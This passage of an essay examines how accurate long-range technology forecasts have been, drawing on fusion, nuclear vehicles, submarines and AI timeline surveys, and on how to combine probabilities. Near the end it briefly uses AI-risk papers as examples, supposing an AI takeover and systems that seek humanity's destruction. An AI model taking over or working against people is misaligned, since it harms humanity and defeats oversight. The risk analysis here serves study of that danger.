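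The 76% figure itself deserves less trust. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague and deleted the forecasters' caveats. They didn't count technologies that nobody foresaw, a limitation they admit is profound. The paper came out in 2018, so the judges gave their verdicts before the forecasts fell due. Some of the forecasts also contradict each other. One is that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms, and another is that an airborne laser will shoot down aircraft. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflict in the same way. At most one forecast in each pair can be true, so these four of the nine forecasts about direct-fire weapons could score about half at best. In their NATO briefing *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) nevertheless summarise the result as 76% "or better".

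They also cite a small study in which researchers checked 18 yes-or-no predictions, made in 1981, about mental health care in 2011. Thirteen (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is modest evidence of skill at forecasting thirty years ahead.

### Why long records teach so little

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) reviewed these studies, including the one Muehlhauser had commissioned from Mullins, and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them. Besides vague wording and missing baselines, he noted that forecasters rarely said how sure they were. This makes their accuracy hard to judge, because being right half the time is a good result for forecasts made with 50% confidence but a bad one for forecasts made with 90%. Hardly anyone had planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had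 little reason to be careful.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts questions with fixed answers and recording their probabilities. His best-known finding is that accuracy declined towards chance by five years out, although Muehlhauser found a smaller decline than he had expected from how people cite it. In 2023, Tetlock's team published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. The questions were about politics and economics, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts of inventions.

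Futurists who score their own forecasts report higher accuracy than Albright found. Andy Hines, a professional futurist, writes on his blog Hinesight that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate, and that Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for his optimism about AI, claimed 78%. Hines found Albright's result somewhat sobering. The forecasts differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but forecasters scoring their own vague statements can easily be lenient.

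Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, paid outside researchers to collect and score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In his 2022 article on the results, *The track record of futurists seems … fine*, he judged Asimov's record quite impressive. Having outsiders score the predictions was an improvement, but Karnofsky chose three of the most famous writers in the field, and writers whose predictions had all been bad might not have stayed so famous. The results are therefore better evidence that long-range forecasting can work than of how often it does.

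A better method is to publish dated predictions and check them as the dates pass. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks posted predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, with dates up to 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) promised to review them every January for 32 years and left the original text unchanged, including the typos. He scores the predictions himself, but anyone can check his scoring.

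*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) surveys attempts to spot new scientific fields early, and finds almost no predictions that were fixed in advance and judged later. One team named ten research communities that it expected to grow exceptionally after 2018 and promised to score its predictions once it had data through 2021, but the survey found no record of the scoring. Most other tests check forecasting methods against past data. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods that extrapolate trends, kept only 25 of the 327 papers it assessed in full. The rest did not describe their methods or data clearly enough, or had not tested their forecasts on data held back for the purpose.

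*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports 2,393 predictions, tested on past data, of whether the best performance in a given capability would advance in a given year from 2005 to 2023. A simple model used four facts about the record so far. Adding twenty facts about products on the market made the ranking worse in most years and the high-probability predictions too confident. Detailed knowledge of a technology may likewise increase a forecaster's confidence more than their accuracy.

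### Forty-five statements about fusion

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that estimated the years until fusion power. They separated estimates for the first plant to feed a grid from those for the first commercial plant, plotted them against the year of publication, and fitted lines and curves. They concluded that the joke about fusion always being 30 years away is technically wrong, because scientists now believe it is only 17.8 years away.

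The straight-line fits don't support this. The expected wait falls by 0.25 years each year for a first plant and by 0.43 for a commercial plant. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two figures, but the table and the next sentence have them right.) If there were no trend, random scatter would produce slopes at least this steep 21% and 17% of the time, respectively. The slopes are also too shallow for the forecasts to be on schedule, which would require the wait to shrink by a full year every year. At 0.25, the expected date of the first plant still gets seven and a half years later each decade.

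The figure of 17.8 comes from a curve that fits the statements about a first plant better (p = 0.017). The curve rises to a wait of 29.2 years in 2006 and then falls, but only two of the 23 statements date from before 2004, so almost no data support the rising half. The curve also contradicts the conclusion drawn from it. In 2022 it gives a wait of 17.8 years, which means a plant in about 2040, but if the curve continues, the wait reaches zero in 2031.

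The collection is a bigger problem, because at least a dozen of its 45 entries just repeat the joke that fusion is always decades away. Takeda and colleagues included them deliberately, reasoning that an author who quotes a number probably believes something like it. That is doubtful, since one entry is a book whose author mentions the joke to dispel it. Popik, in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, traces the 30-year version in print to 1990, when the physicist Robert Park added that fusion now seemed to be 60 years away.

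The joke that commercial fusion is always decades away accounts for 11 of the 26 entries about it. The joke puts fusion 50 years away in the entries from 1996 to 2011, 40 years away in 2014 and 2015, and 30 years away from 2018. Part of the recent rise in scientists' confidence therefore comes from a change in which version of the joke they quote.

Two editions of one book, which are separate entries, offer a more telling comparison. The 2005 edition says a power plant could be putting electricity into the grid within 30 years, and the 2012 edition also says 30 years.

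Nine of the statements fall due by the end of 2026, taking the midpoint where they give a range. No fusion plant supplies a grid yet, but most of the nine are not failed forecasts. One is the joke. Three set a lower limit, such as "at least 25 years away" in 2000, and have been right so far. One was about designing a plant, not operating it. Two are passing remarks from 1989 and 1991 that are too vague to score. The other two are a 2025 target for a demonstration plant, given in a 2005 history of the American programme, and a 2016 article's estimate that commercial fusion electricity was probably ten years away. The target was missed, and the estimate will almost certainly prove wrong within weeks.

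Two forecasts, both wrong, are too few to estimate a failure rate. They are also a biased sample, because the forecasts that come due first are those that predicted the shortest waits, which are the most likely to be too optimistic. Scoring a collection before most of its forecasts come due will therefore overstate the failure rate.

### Predictions and surveys about AI

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away, and the experts disagreed considerably with one another. Predictions current in 2012 also looked much like old ones that had already failed.

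That was good evidence that expertise added little to these dates, but weaker evidence that the dates were wrong, since most had not yet passed. A 20-year forecast made in 2012 is still pending. The research project AI Impacts later corrected the dataset and found that the few predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI fewer years away than later ones did. It also found that people who had made public predictions expected human-level AI sooner than similar people who answered surveys. People who expect something dramatic soon have more reason to publish, so published predictions are likely to lean early.

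Surveys reduce that bias by asking everyone in a defined group. In the largest series, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would outperform people at every task. The group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Other respondents in 2023 were asked when all occupations could be fully automated, and their date was 2116. The 69-year gap between two such similar questions suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording. The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys also suggests that these dates are rough estimates.

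A few of the nearer forecasts can now be checked. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write high-school essays as well as people by 2026, and language models could do so about three years earlier. This doesn't show that the longer-range forecasts are right, but the error is the opposite of that in fusion forecasts, which expected progress too soon.

### What a base rate can support

Muehlhauser observes that each side in the argument over long-range forecasting lists the cases that suit it, and neither list is a representative sample. Someone could fill a book with 100 failed forecasts whether 900 of 1,000 forecasts had come true or only 100. We can learn how forecasts fail from the atomic car and the nuclear bomber, but almost nothing about how often they fail. People remember these two because they failed expensively or absurdly, while hardly anyone now thinks of direct satellite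 television as a forecast that came true.

The scoring studies count failed forecasts as well as successful ones, but the forecasters chose what to predict. They could raise their scores with easy forecasts, and probably did so with forecasts about population. The researchers then scored only the forecasts they could judge. With those limits, the studies suggest that roughly half of specific technology forecasts made ten to thirty years ahead describe something that exists in some form by the predicted date. Far fewer describe something that arrives close to that date. Forecasts about handling information do much better than forecasts about moving, protecting or destroying things.

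None of the studies separates conceptual forecasts from the rest. Computers were already in use in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener's successful computing forecasts extended a trend they could measure. Ideas without a working example, such as human hibernation, did worst. The base rate for conceptual forecasts is therefore probably below 45%, but nobody has measured how far below. The studies are even less useful for judging forecasts of danger, because a warning that led people to avert the danger would count as a miss.

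A starting probability anywhere from about 10% to 40% is defensible for a conceptual forecast about physical machinery with a target date. For software, the range should be higher, because computing forecasts have the best record, and wider, because most of those forecasts extended existing trends.

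## What the failed forecasts have in common

The scoring studies estimate how often technology forecasts fail, but they give little idea why. The cases explain more if one identifies which of the four claims failed in each. When the forecast is of a danger, the possibility claim is that the catastrophe is physically possible, and the engineering claim is that an accident or experiment could set it off.

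| Case | Claim that failed | What stopped it | How people settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic car | Engineering | Weight of the shield | Calculation; nobody built one |
| Nuclear bomber | Engineering at the required performance, then use | Weight and heat, then missiles and tankers | Ground tests and cancellation in 1961 |
| Fusion power station | Date, repeatedly; engineering and use still open | Leaking heat, shortage of money, materials | Unsettled |
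| Passenger airship | Use | Faster aeroplanes | The market |
| Travel in vacuum tubes | Date; engineering and use still open | Cost and difficulty of the route | Unsettled |
| Burning of the atmosphere | Possibility | Hot air loses energy faster than nitrogen can supply it | Calculation, then measured reaction rates |
| Polywater | Possibility | The samples were impure water | Chemical analysis |
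| Collider disasters | Possibility, very probably | Known physics | Cosmic rays, stars and collider data |
| Lunar microbes | A premise of fact | The Moon had no life | Samples, then meteorites |
| Ordinary gene-splicing | Engineering | Weak bacteria that misread animal genes | Laboratory tests |
| Wheat famine | None | Fertiliser made from air | People averted it |

The laws of nature ruled out three of the six feared dangers but none of the five hoped-for technologies. Eleven famous cases can't establish a failure rate, but they can test explanations, because a feature that supposedly causes failure should be missing from the successes.

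### Features that might explain the failures

Forecasters have often judged a whole machine by one impressive number. For atomic cars and aircraft, it was the energy ratio between uranium and petrol. For fusion, it was the energy released by deuterium and tritium, about four times as much per pound as uranium-235. For vacuum-tube travel, it was a journey from London to Edinburgh in minutes. Airships fit this pattern less well, because paying passengers could see what an airship did. The energy ratio between uranium and petrol also favoured nuclear power stations and submarines, which work, so an impressive number is a poor warning sign by itself. It misleads when it measures something that hardly limits the machine, such as fuel weight in a family car.

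A better explanation seems to be that some burdens grow with the benefits, as they did in fusion. Tokamaks lost heat faster as they were heated harder, so quadrupling the heating only doubled the heat in the plasma. Neutron damage to a power station's walls would also rise in step with its output. Airships had a similar problem with speed, because doubling an airship's speed takes about eight times the engine power.

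The reactor shield was different because its weight depends only slightly on power. A small vehicle has to carry nearly as much shielding as a large one, which ruled out the nuclear-powered car. A large enough machine can carry a nearly fixed weight like this, but a burden that grows with the machine requires a better design, such as the H-mode that doubled the confinement time in tokamaks.

Several forecasts failed because rival technologies improved, which ordinary forecasting methods tend to miss. Elzen, Geels and colleagues (2002), in *Socio-Technical Scenarios as a tool for Transition Policy*, criticise many forecasters for projecting each new technology's price and performance as though no other technology affected it. They also describe the "sailing ship effect", in which an established technology improves when a new one threatens it, as sailing ships did when steamships appeared.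 The nuclear bomber had to compete with new missiles and with conventional bombers that could be refuelled in the air. Fusion's rivals are still getting cheaper. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2020. The atomic car is an exception, since it would have lost even to the petrol car of 1945.

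A technology that has lost to its rivals can later gain on them. Elzen and colleagues quote sceptics who said that electric cars "have been, are and always will be the technology of the future". Batteries then improved, and according to the International Energy Agency, more than a fifth of new cars sold in 2024 were electric, including plug-in hybrids. In 2002 the sceptics had a century of evidence that electric cars had not been widely adopted, but they were wrong to assume that this would never change.

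The atomic car had no customer with a firm need, and neither did fusion for most of its history. The bomber fits this pattern only in part, because the Air Force had a formal requirement for one in the mid-1950s. Airships had customers but later lost them.

The Soviet Union shows how much a determined customer can matter. Vaclav Smil, in the preface to his book on failed inventions, excerpted by Форостина and Гусєв in *Добре забуте нове*, distinguishes invention from innovation, the work of bringing an invention into general use. Soviet scientists invented a great deal, and where the state badly wanted something, as with fighter aircraft and nuclear warheads, Soviet industry kept up with America's. But in its last years the country still made almost half its steel in open-hearth furnaces, an 1860s technology that Western Europe, North America and Japan had given up.

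Promoters controlled many of the estimates. Oak Ridge, which wanted to build the aircraft reactor, thought in 1950 that the Lexington study had been too gloomy, but Lexington's figures held up better. DuBridge, who was independent, foresaw nuclear submarines and warned against expecting cheap nuclear power soon. In both comparisons the people with less at stake did better, though two comparisons are limited evidence.

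A technology can succeed even when its promoters mislead people about it. Rao recounts from Smil's book how General Motors promoted lead as a petrol additive to stop engines from knocking. The company dismissed the health concerns and claimed that no alternative existed. Ethanol was an alternative, but General Motors could not have controlled the ethanol industry. Leaded petrol worked as promised and sold for half a century, but the company's assurance about safety was wrong. Knowing that promoters control the estimates therefore helps more in predicting the direction of the errors than in predicting whether the technology will arrive.

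### Why the submarine succeeded

The nuclear submarine can be compared closely with the nuclear aircraft, because the same country developed both in the same years, based on the same argument about energy density. Westinghouse began work on the Navy's reactor at the end of 1948. By the summer of 1953, a full-size prototype in Idaho had run long enough to take a submarine across the Atlantic. USS Nautilus first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955, a year before a reactor first ran a jet engine on the ground.

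Weight accounts for much of the difference. Nautilus displaced about 4,100 tonnes under water. To allow a direct comparison, the table lists Nautilus with the shield that the Lexington study estimated for an aircraft. Its actual shield had a different design and may well have been heavier.

| | Family car | Bomber the size of a B-36 | Nautilus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 1.5 tonnes | 185 tonnes | 4,100 tonnes |
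| Shield | 12 tonnes | 145 tonnes | 145 tonnes (assumed) |
| Shield as share of total | 800% | 78% | 3.5% |
| Value of an engine that needs no air | None | None | Weeks under water instead of two or three days |
| Main rivals | Petrol car | Tankers and missiles | Batteries, hydrogen peroxide |

Even a 500-tonne shield would have been only an eighth of the submarine's weight. A submarine must also weigh as much as the water it displaces or it can't dive, so designers often add lead ballast anyway. The crew worked in front of the reactor and behind it, and the sea absorbed much of the radiation that left through the sides. Heat was also easier to handle, because the submarine's reactor heated water to less than 300 °C to make steam, whereas General Electric wanted air at 815 °C or more for its jet engine. A low temperature wastes fuel, but the submarine needed so little fuel that the waste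 was acceptable.

Running without air mattered even more. Nautilus's engines delivered about 10 megawatts. A diesel engine of that power, turning 30% of its heat into work, would burn about 67 tonnes of fuel a day and use 3.4 times that weight in oxygen, or nearly 230 tonnes. A car or an aeroplane takes its oxygen from the air, but a submerged submarine would have to carry it. Two weeks of fuel and oxygen would weigh as much as Nautilus itself. In the same two weeks, the reactor would split about a kilogram of uranium.

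The actual rivals of the nuclear-powered Nautilus were submarines that ran on lead-acid batteries under water. These batteries hold about 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, roughly 1/400 as much as petrol. An American submarine of the Second World War could travel roughly 180 km under water, at 2 knots for about 48 hours. The German Type XXI, the best of the period, could travel about 630 km at 5 knots. On a voyage to Puerto Rico in May 1955, Nautilus covered about 2,200 km under water in less than ninety hours and still had most of its fuel.

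These rivals were improving quickly. The Type XXI's batteries took it several times as far as the American boat's did, and snorkels let diesel submarines draw in air while just below the surface. Britain built two experimental submarines that burned fuel with hydrogen peroxide and were fast for a few hours at a time. None of these came close to matching nuclear submarines. Improving rivals defeat a new technology when its advantage is small enough for them to match. The nuclear bomber's advantage was range, which the B-52 could match once tankers could refuel it.

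Weight and air may not explain everything, because the submarine programme was also better run. Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who led it, held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and its goal barely changed. The aircraft programme answered to two authorities and went through eight versions. But the submarine programme could also recover from a bad decision. The liquid sodium coolant in the Navy's second nuclear submarine, Seawolf, caused so much trouble that the Navy replaced the whole reactor with one like that of Nautilus. On an aircraft with 2% of its weight left for payload, such a mistake would probably have ended the project.

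The merchant ship Savannah could easily carry a reactor and shield but had little need for nuclear power. The American government launched it in 1959 to demonstrate peaceful uses of atomic power. It was several times heavier than Nautilus, and its machinery worked. But a cargo ship has plenty of air for burning oil and can refuel in port. Savannah needed about $2 million a year more in subsidy than a similar oil-burning ship, and the government retired it in the early 1970s. The oil price rose steeply soon afterwards, and by some estimates Savannah would then have cost no more to run than its competitors. Nuclear power lasted at sea in warships and Russian icebreakers, whose owners value long voyages without refuelling enough to pay for them.

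Brooks, the roboticist who scores his own predictions every January, offers another explanation. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology’s Commercial Success*, he argues that one can estimate with some confidence whether a technology will succeed if it builds on a large body of earlier work, as electric cars and reusable rockets do, and that completely new ideas are much harder to judge. Nautilus fits this well because it put a new source of heat into a familiar kind of vessel driven by familiar steam turbines. The aeroplane needed a new reactor, new engines and new materials all at once. But the atomic car failed even though it would have kept the rest of the car much as it was. Earlier work makes a forecast easier to check, but the check can show that the machine won't work.

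### What historians and analysts of innovation conclude

Researchers who study failed technology forecasts mostly fault forecasters for focusing on the technology and neglecting the society around it. In *De invloed van de informatiemaatschappij op verkeer en vervoer*, a study for the Dutch transport ministry, Geels and Smit (1997) compared old predictions of how information technology would change traffic with what had happened, to learn which characteristics of a prediction affected whether it came true. In *Failed technology futures*, Geels and Smit (2000) drew seven lessons about pitfalls and neglected aspects. One of their conclusions is that forecasters often overlook or misjudge the social changes a new technology requires. For instance, the prediction that computers would empty the roads by letting people work at home also depends on employers, house prices and what people do with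 the time they save.

The historian Joseph Corn reached a similar view in *Imagining Tomorrow* (1986), a collection of essays on past American visions of the future. He named three recurring fallacies: expecting a new technology to change everything, expecting it to arrive in a society that otherwise stays the same, and expecting it to cure social problems. Ford's Nucleon illustrates the second, since drivers would have exchanged reactor cores at something very like a petrol station. Paul Ceruzzi's essay in the book describes the reverse error of underestimating a technology. Some computer pioneers thought a handful of machines would meet the whole country's needs because they pictured the computer doing only the jobs they themselves had in mind.

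The historian David Edgerton puts more of the blame on promoters. In *The Shock of the Old* he argues that they too often set the agenda for discussing technology, and that people write its history as though there were no alternatives, though nearly every technology has them. He quotes a writer of 1948 who thought atomic energy and supersonic flight in the stratosphere were about to bring a fourth industrial revolution. Edgerton says most inventions are never used. The management consultants' "hype cycle", a curve in which excitement about a technology collapses and then recovers to a steady level, can suggest otherwise. Prospect's *escaping the tech hype cycle* warns that readers easily take the curve to mean that everyone will eventually adopt every technology, and that technology companies like this reading.

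Geels and Smit add that exaggeration serves a purpose early on, because broad promises attract people and money to a technology. Sober assessments come later, and they regard this shift as inherent in technological development. If they are right, a fading promise is weak evidence against a technology, because successful technologies would go through the same stage.

Van der Duin, Trott and Ortt (2024), in *Failed technology management*, name a more specific error, "future technology myopia". Developers work on a problem without noticing that a different technology will solve it, or make it disappear, before theirs is ready. The paper's main example is the thin television. Buyers wanted flatter sets, so one large manufacturer spent about a billion euros on a slimmer version of the old glass tube. By the time it was ready, it had been overtaken by liquid-crystal screens, which another team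 in the same company had been working on for other purposes.

They expect the error when development takes a long time, the problem is complex and changes erratically, and many other solutions exist. The nuclear bomber met all three conditions. The submarine took about six years to develop, the problem it addressed stayed the same, and it had few alternatives. Fusion meets at least the conditions about time and alternatives.

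Their evidence is thin, however. Their source for the cost of the slim tube is a private conversation with a former research director. Their other example is carbon capture, which they suggest may be obsolete before it is widespread. That is itself a forecast, and it relies on a prominent critic of the technology. The television case also fits their definition badly. They say that in this kind of myopia the winning technology develops faster from the start and the losing company doesn't know about it, but liquid-crystal screens began as the worse product, in the same company.

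MIT Technology Review has published a yearly list of ten breakthrough technologies since 2001. Fábio Duarte and James Scott taught a course at MIT about the list. According to MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops*, the course led to Duarte's January 2026 article in the magazine on why some of the choices had failed. An earlier essay, Duarte and Zhang's *techno-optimism and the flop* (2025), suggests separating the purpose of a technology from its form. Google's Project Loon, on the 2015 list, was meant to bring the internet to remote places by balloon. Google closed it in 2021, but Starlink's satellites now provide that access, so the forecast was right about internet from the sky but wrong about balloons.

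This suggestion helps with scoring but makes it easier for a forecast to count as correct. By the same reasoning, missiles fulfilled the forecast of the nuclear bomber, because they can reach any target in the world from a base deep inside the United States, but that would have been little help to anyone who had invested in the bomber. The essay also raises the possibility that the magazine favours technologies the media are excited about, or ones that suit its own readers, but it doesn't test either idea.

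The reasons the nuclear aeroplane and the nuclear car failed were predictable, even though the dates were not. No one in 1946 could have predicted that a new president would cancel the aeroplane in March 1961, but the Lexington study identified the weight of its shield as the central problem in 1948, and Goodman warned about the weight of a car's shield in 1945. MIT Technology Review's *The Top Technology Failures of 2014* (2014) took the contrary view that every failed technology fails in its own way, for reasons nobody can predict. Immediate causes do vary as much as its examples, which included technologies brought down by Supreme Court decisions, public opinion and dishonest graduate students.

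### Why the feared catastrophes differ

Physicists could put an upper limit on the risk from colliders because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions in nature. Quartz in moist air could have provided a similar natural test for polywater, and meteorites from the Moon did provide one for lunar microbes.

Examples from nature can show only that a technology is possible, which was seldom in doubt. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and the Sun proved that fusion releases energy. In 1972 French scientists discovered that a natural fission reactor had run in a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago. None of these examples shows what a power station would cost.

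The difference comes from what has to happen for each forecast to come true. If high-energy collisions could destroy planets, they would do so wherever they occurred, without anyone intending it, so a long record of harmless collisions is strong evidence against the fear. A power station exists only if people deliberately assemble thousands of parts, so we would expect to find none in nature whether or not people can build one.

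A refuted danger also tends to stay refuted, because the objection is usually a fact about nature. Chemists rejected polywater within four years of Donahoe's warning, and no change in prices will revive it. Forecasts of fusion power, by contrast, have remained unsettled for seventy years. Refuting the claim that fusion power can be made to work would require trying every promising design, and a change in the cost of rival energy sources could revive or defeat the claim that it will be used at any time.

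Natural experiments help only when they are close enough to what people plan to do. In the 1970s the Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis argued that gut bacteria constantly meet DNA from their hosts' dying cells, so many of the combinations that Berg's group feared must have arisen in nature long ago. His argument was reasonable for accidental mixtures, but it doesn't cover combinations that people select because they are unusual. Researchers had deliberately added a mouse gene to the mousepox virus that killed resistant mice, and no one has found a natural counterpart to mirror bacteria.

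A warning can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. *What we got wrong*, the EU Institute for Security Studies' review of its own mistaken forecasts, gives six reasons for them, including bias towards the status quo, linear thinking and the influence of hope and fear. Another is a change in policy, which it calls "perhaps the best way to be wrong". Forecasts of atomic cars could not have failed this way, since nobody was trying to prevent atomic cars.

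None of the feared events in the table happened. The warning about leaded petrol, by contrast, came true. Doctors objected to it publicly in the 1920s, and people had known since ancient Greece that lead was poisonous. Their warning relied on a known poison and a plan to spread it along roads, whereas the fears about polywater and strangelets required a substance that nobody had shown to exist.

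## How much past failures should lower confidence in a new argument

Atomic cars, nuclear-powered bombers and fusion power stations all had respectable arguments behind them, and none has arrived. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives a method for deciding how far that record should count against a new argument of the same kind. The result depends on how often good arguments turn up for things that never happen, which people rarely ask about.

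### What a good argument is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of proposed technologies arrive within thirty years, and that a good-looking argument exists in advance for 90% of those that arrive and 30% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 arrive, and 45 of these have a good-looking argument. Of the 950 that don't arrive, 285 have one too. So 45 of the 330 proposals with a good-looking argument arrive, or about 14%.

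The likelihood ratio measures how much the argument helped. It is how many times as often a piece of evidence appears when a claim is true as when it is false, which here is 90% divided by 30%, or 3. Multiplying the starting odds (5% is 1 to 19) by this ratio gives 3 to 19, or 3 chances in 22, which is the same 14%.

Now suppose someone reviews the old proposals and finds that 60% of the ones that failed had good arguments behind them. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the forecast rises only to about 7%.

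| Share of failures that had a good argument | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the new technology arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 49% |
| 30% | 3 | 14% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| 90% | 1 | 5% |

The new argument is equally good in every row. Past failures should lower confidence in it to the extent that they show how easily people can produce such arguments for things that don't work.

A single failure, even a famous one, changes the forecast little. If 30 of 100 failed proposals had a good argument and someone finds another failure that also had one, the share rises to 31 in 101, and the forecast drops from 13.6% to 13.4%. Estimating the share also requires counting the failed proposals that never had a good argument, and hardly anyone writes about those.

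Some arguments are much weaker evidence than others. Uranium's energy advantage applied equally to all five vehicles Goodman discussed, so it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and left each vehicle's chance of success at the base rate of 20%. Comparing the shield's weight with the vehicle's was far more informative. The shield would have weighed about eight times as much as a car, 78% as much as a bomber and 3.5% as much as a submarine, so the comparison counted against the two that failed, the car and the bomber.

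Repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger evidence. Two independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would turn odds of 1 to 19 into 9 to 19, or 32%, but two versions of one argument leave the forecast at 14%. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many indicators to judge whether an AI system might be conscious, treats them as independent to keep the model manageable and notes that this may count the same evidence twice. It cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. Similarly, if a reader in 1946 saw atomic cars predicted in ten magazines, all ten predictions probably relied on the same energy ratio.

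### Multiplying the four claims

A forecaster can also estimate the probability of a forecast from its four claims, as with the rooftop pool, by multiplying the probability of each claim given that the earlier ones hold. With invented values of 0.95 for possibility, 0.7 for engineering, 0.4 for use and 0.5 for the date, the result is about 13%.

Strong physics supports only the 0.95. If the physics became certain, the product would rise from 13.3% to 14%, whereas doubling the chance of use to 0.8 would raise it to about 27%. An advocate who spends a whole book on the laws of nature can therefore add less than one percentage point to the forecast, because the physics estimate has the least room to improve.

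Even the first value should stay a little below 1. Ord and colleagues recall that Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the known behaviour of heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Its true age is about 4.5 billion years. Kelvin left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, though geophysicists now think his main error was assuming that the Earth's interior does not flow.

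The 13% from this chain and the 14% from the likelihood ratio both rest on invented figures, so their agreement is a coincidence. They are two estimates of the same probability, and multiplying them would discount the forecast twice. Comparing them is still useful, because if a chain gives 60% for a kind of proposal that succeeds 5% of the time, its author should be able to explain why this case is so different.

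### Steps that depend on one another

The probabilities of the steps in such chains can be multiplied even when the steps are correlated, contrary to a common objection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which uses the multiplication rule to break down the risk of a permanent catastrophe, points out that the rule doesn't require independence. It does require the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened, and people often use the probability as it looks today instead.

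In August 2015, the American election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, according to Grindley, in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* describes the "six stages of doom" he foresaw for Trump's campaign. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gives a 1.6% chance of surviving all six, close to Silver's estimate. Trump won the nomination, and Silver wrote that he and his staff had made a big mistake and had not merely been unlucky.

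An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump had unusually loyal voters and would survive each stage with a probability of 95%, and a 90% chance that he was an ordinary outsider who would survive each with a probability of 45%. His chance of surviving the first stage is then 50%. If he survives the first five, he probably has loyal voters, so his chance of surviving the sixth is 86%. His chance of surviving all six is 8%, about five times the 1.6% he would have if each stage were an independent 50% chance.

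Dangers can have the same structure. Kent splits the feared strangelet disaster at RHIC into five conditions. The first three concern whether the collider could make a stable, negatively charged strangelet, and the last two whether the strangelet would survive being slowed down and then start a runaway reaction. Kent writes that the theoretical arguments against the first three are generally thought convincing, but that if those three held, the last two would be plausible. A reviewer who gave every condition a 1% chance would put the chance of disaster at one in ten billion. Raising the last two to 50% each gives one in four million, 2,500 times higher. These figures are also invented, and most physicists would put the first three conditions far below 1%.

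Dependence between claims can also lower the probability that all of them are true. A nuclear-powered bomber that took twenty years to perfect would have competed with better missiles and tankers than one that took five, so slower engineering would have weakened the claim that the bomber would be useful.

### Several routes and too many steps

An outcome can often come about in several ways, and a chain covers only one of them. When the routes exclude each other, their probabilities add. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the probability of an AI catastrophe as the sum of two paths that both begin with the arrival of transformative AI and an AI takeover. With invented values of 50% for the arrival, 20% for the takeover and 30% for each of the two flaws that could make the takeover fatal, one path contributes 3% and the other 2.1%. Leaving out the second path would understate the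 risk by about two-fifths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that leaving any route out of the total means assuming its probability is zero.

Fusion also has several routes that might work, including magnets, lasers and newer designs. If three designs each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 49%. But all three need tritium and materials that survive neutrons. If there is a 50% chance of solving those shared problems, and each design then has an independent 40% chance, each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 39%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which ten safety measures each fail 10% of the time but always fail together, so the chance that all ten fail is still 10%.

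The most serious objection to multiplying the probabilities of each step is that a long enough chain makes any forecast look unlikely, because people are reluctant to say they are 99% sure of anything. Someone in 1948 could have listed twenty things that had to go right for a nuclear submarine, from the purity of the fuel to the seals on the pumps. Giving each an 80% chance would have put the whole project at about 1%. Even a 90% chance overall would have required 99.5% for each step, which sounds overconfident for a pump seal. But an engineer would have replaced a bad seal and carried on, so most of those steps were not points at which the project could fail.

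Critics call it the multiple-stage fallacy when someone lists many steps that an outcome requires and so makes it look unlikely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite, in which someone lists many routes to an outcome to make it look likely. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them happens.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps is valid, but the result depends as much on which steps are chosen as on the numbers assigned to them. A sensible check is to run the same method on forecasts whose outcomes are known. If it would have given Nautilus a 1% chance, it is no use for judging other forecasts. Splitting an argument into four broad claims leaves less room for abuse than splitting it into twenty narrow ones, though a forecaster can still get almost any answer by being slightly pessimistic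 about each.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) shows how widely estimates of the risk from AI can vary. It lists four ways humanity might survive powerful AI: the technology stops improving, people ban further work on it, the systems don't seek our destruction, or we reliably detect and disable those that do. Destruction requires all four to fail. If each has a 10% chance of working once the others have failed, the probability of destruction is 66%. At 50% each it is 6%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. The formula is correct in every case, and nearly all the disagreement is about which probabilities to use.

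### Which past cases to count

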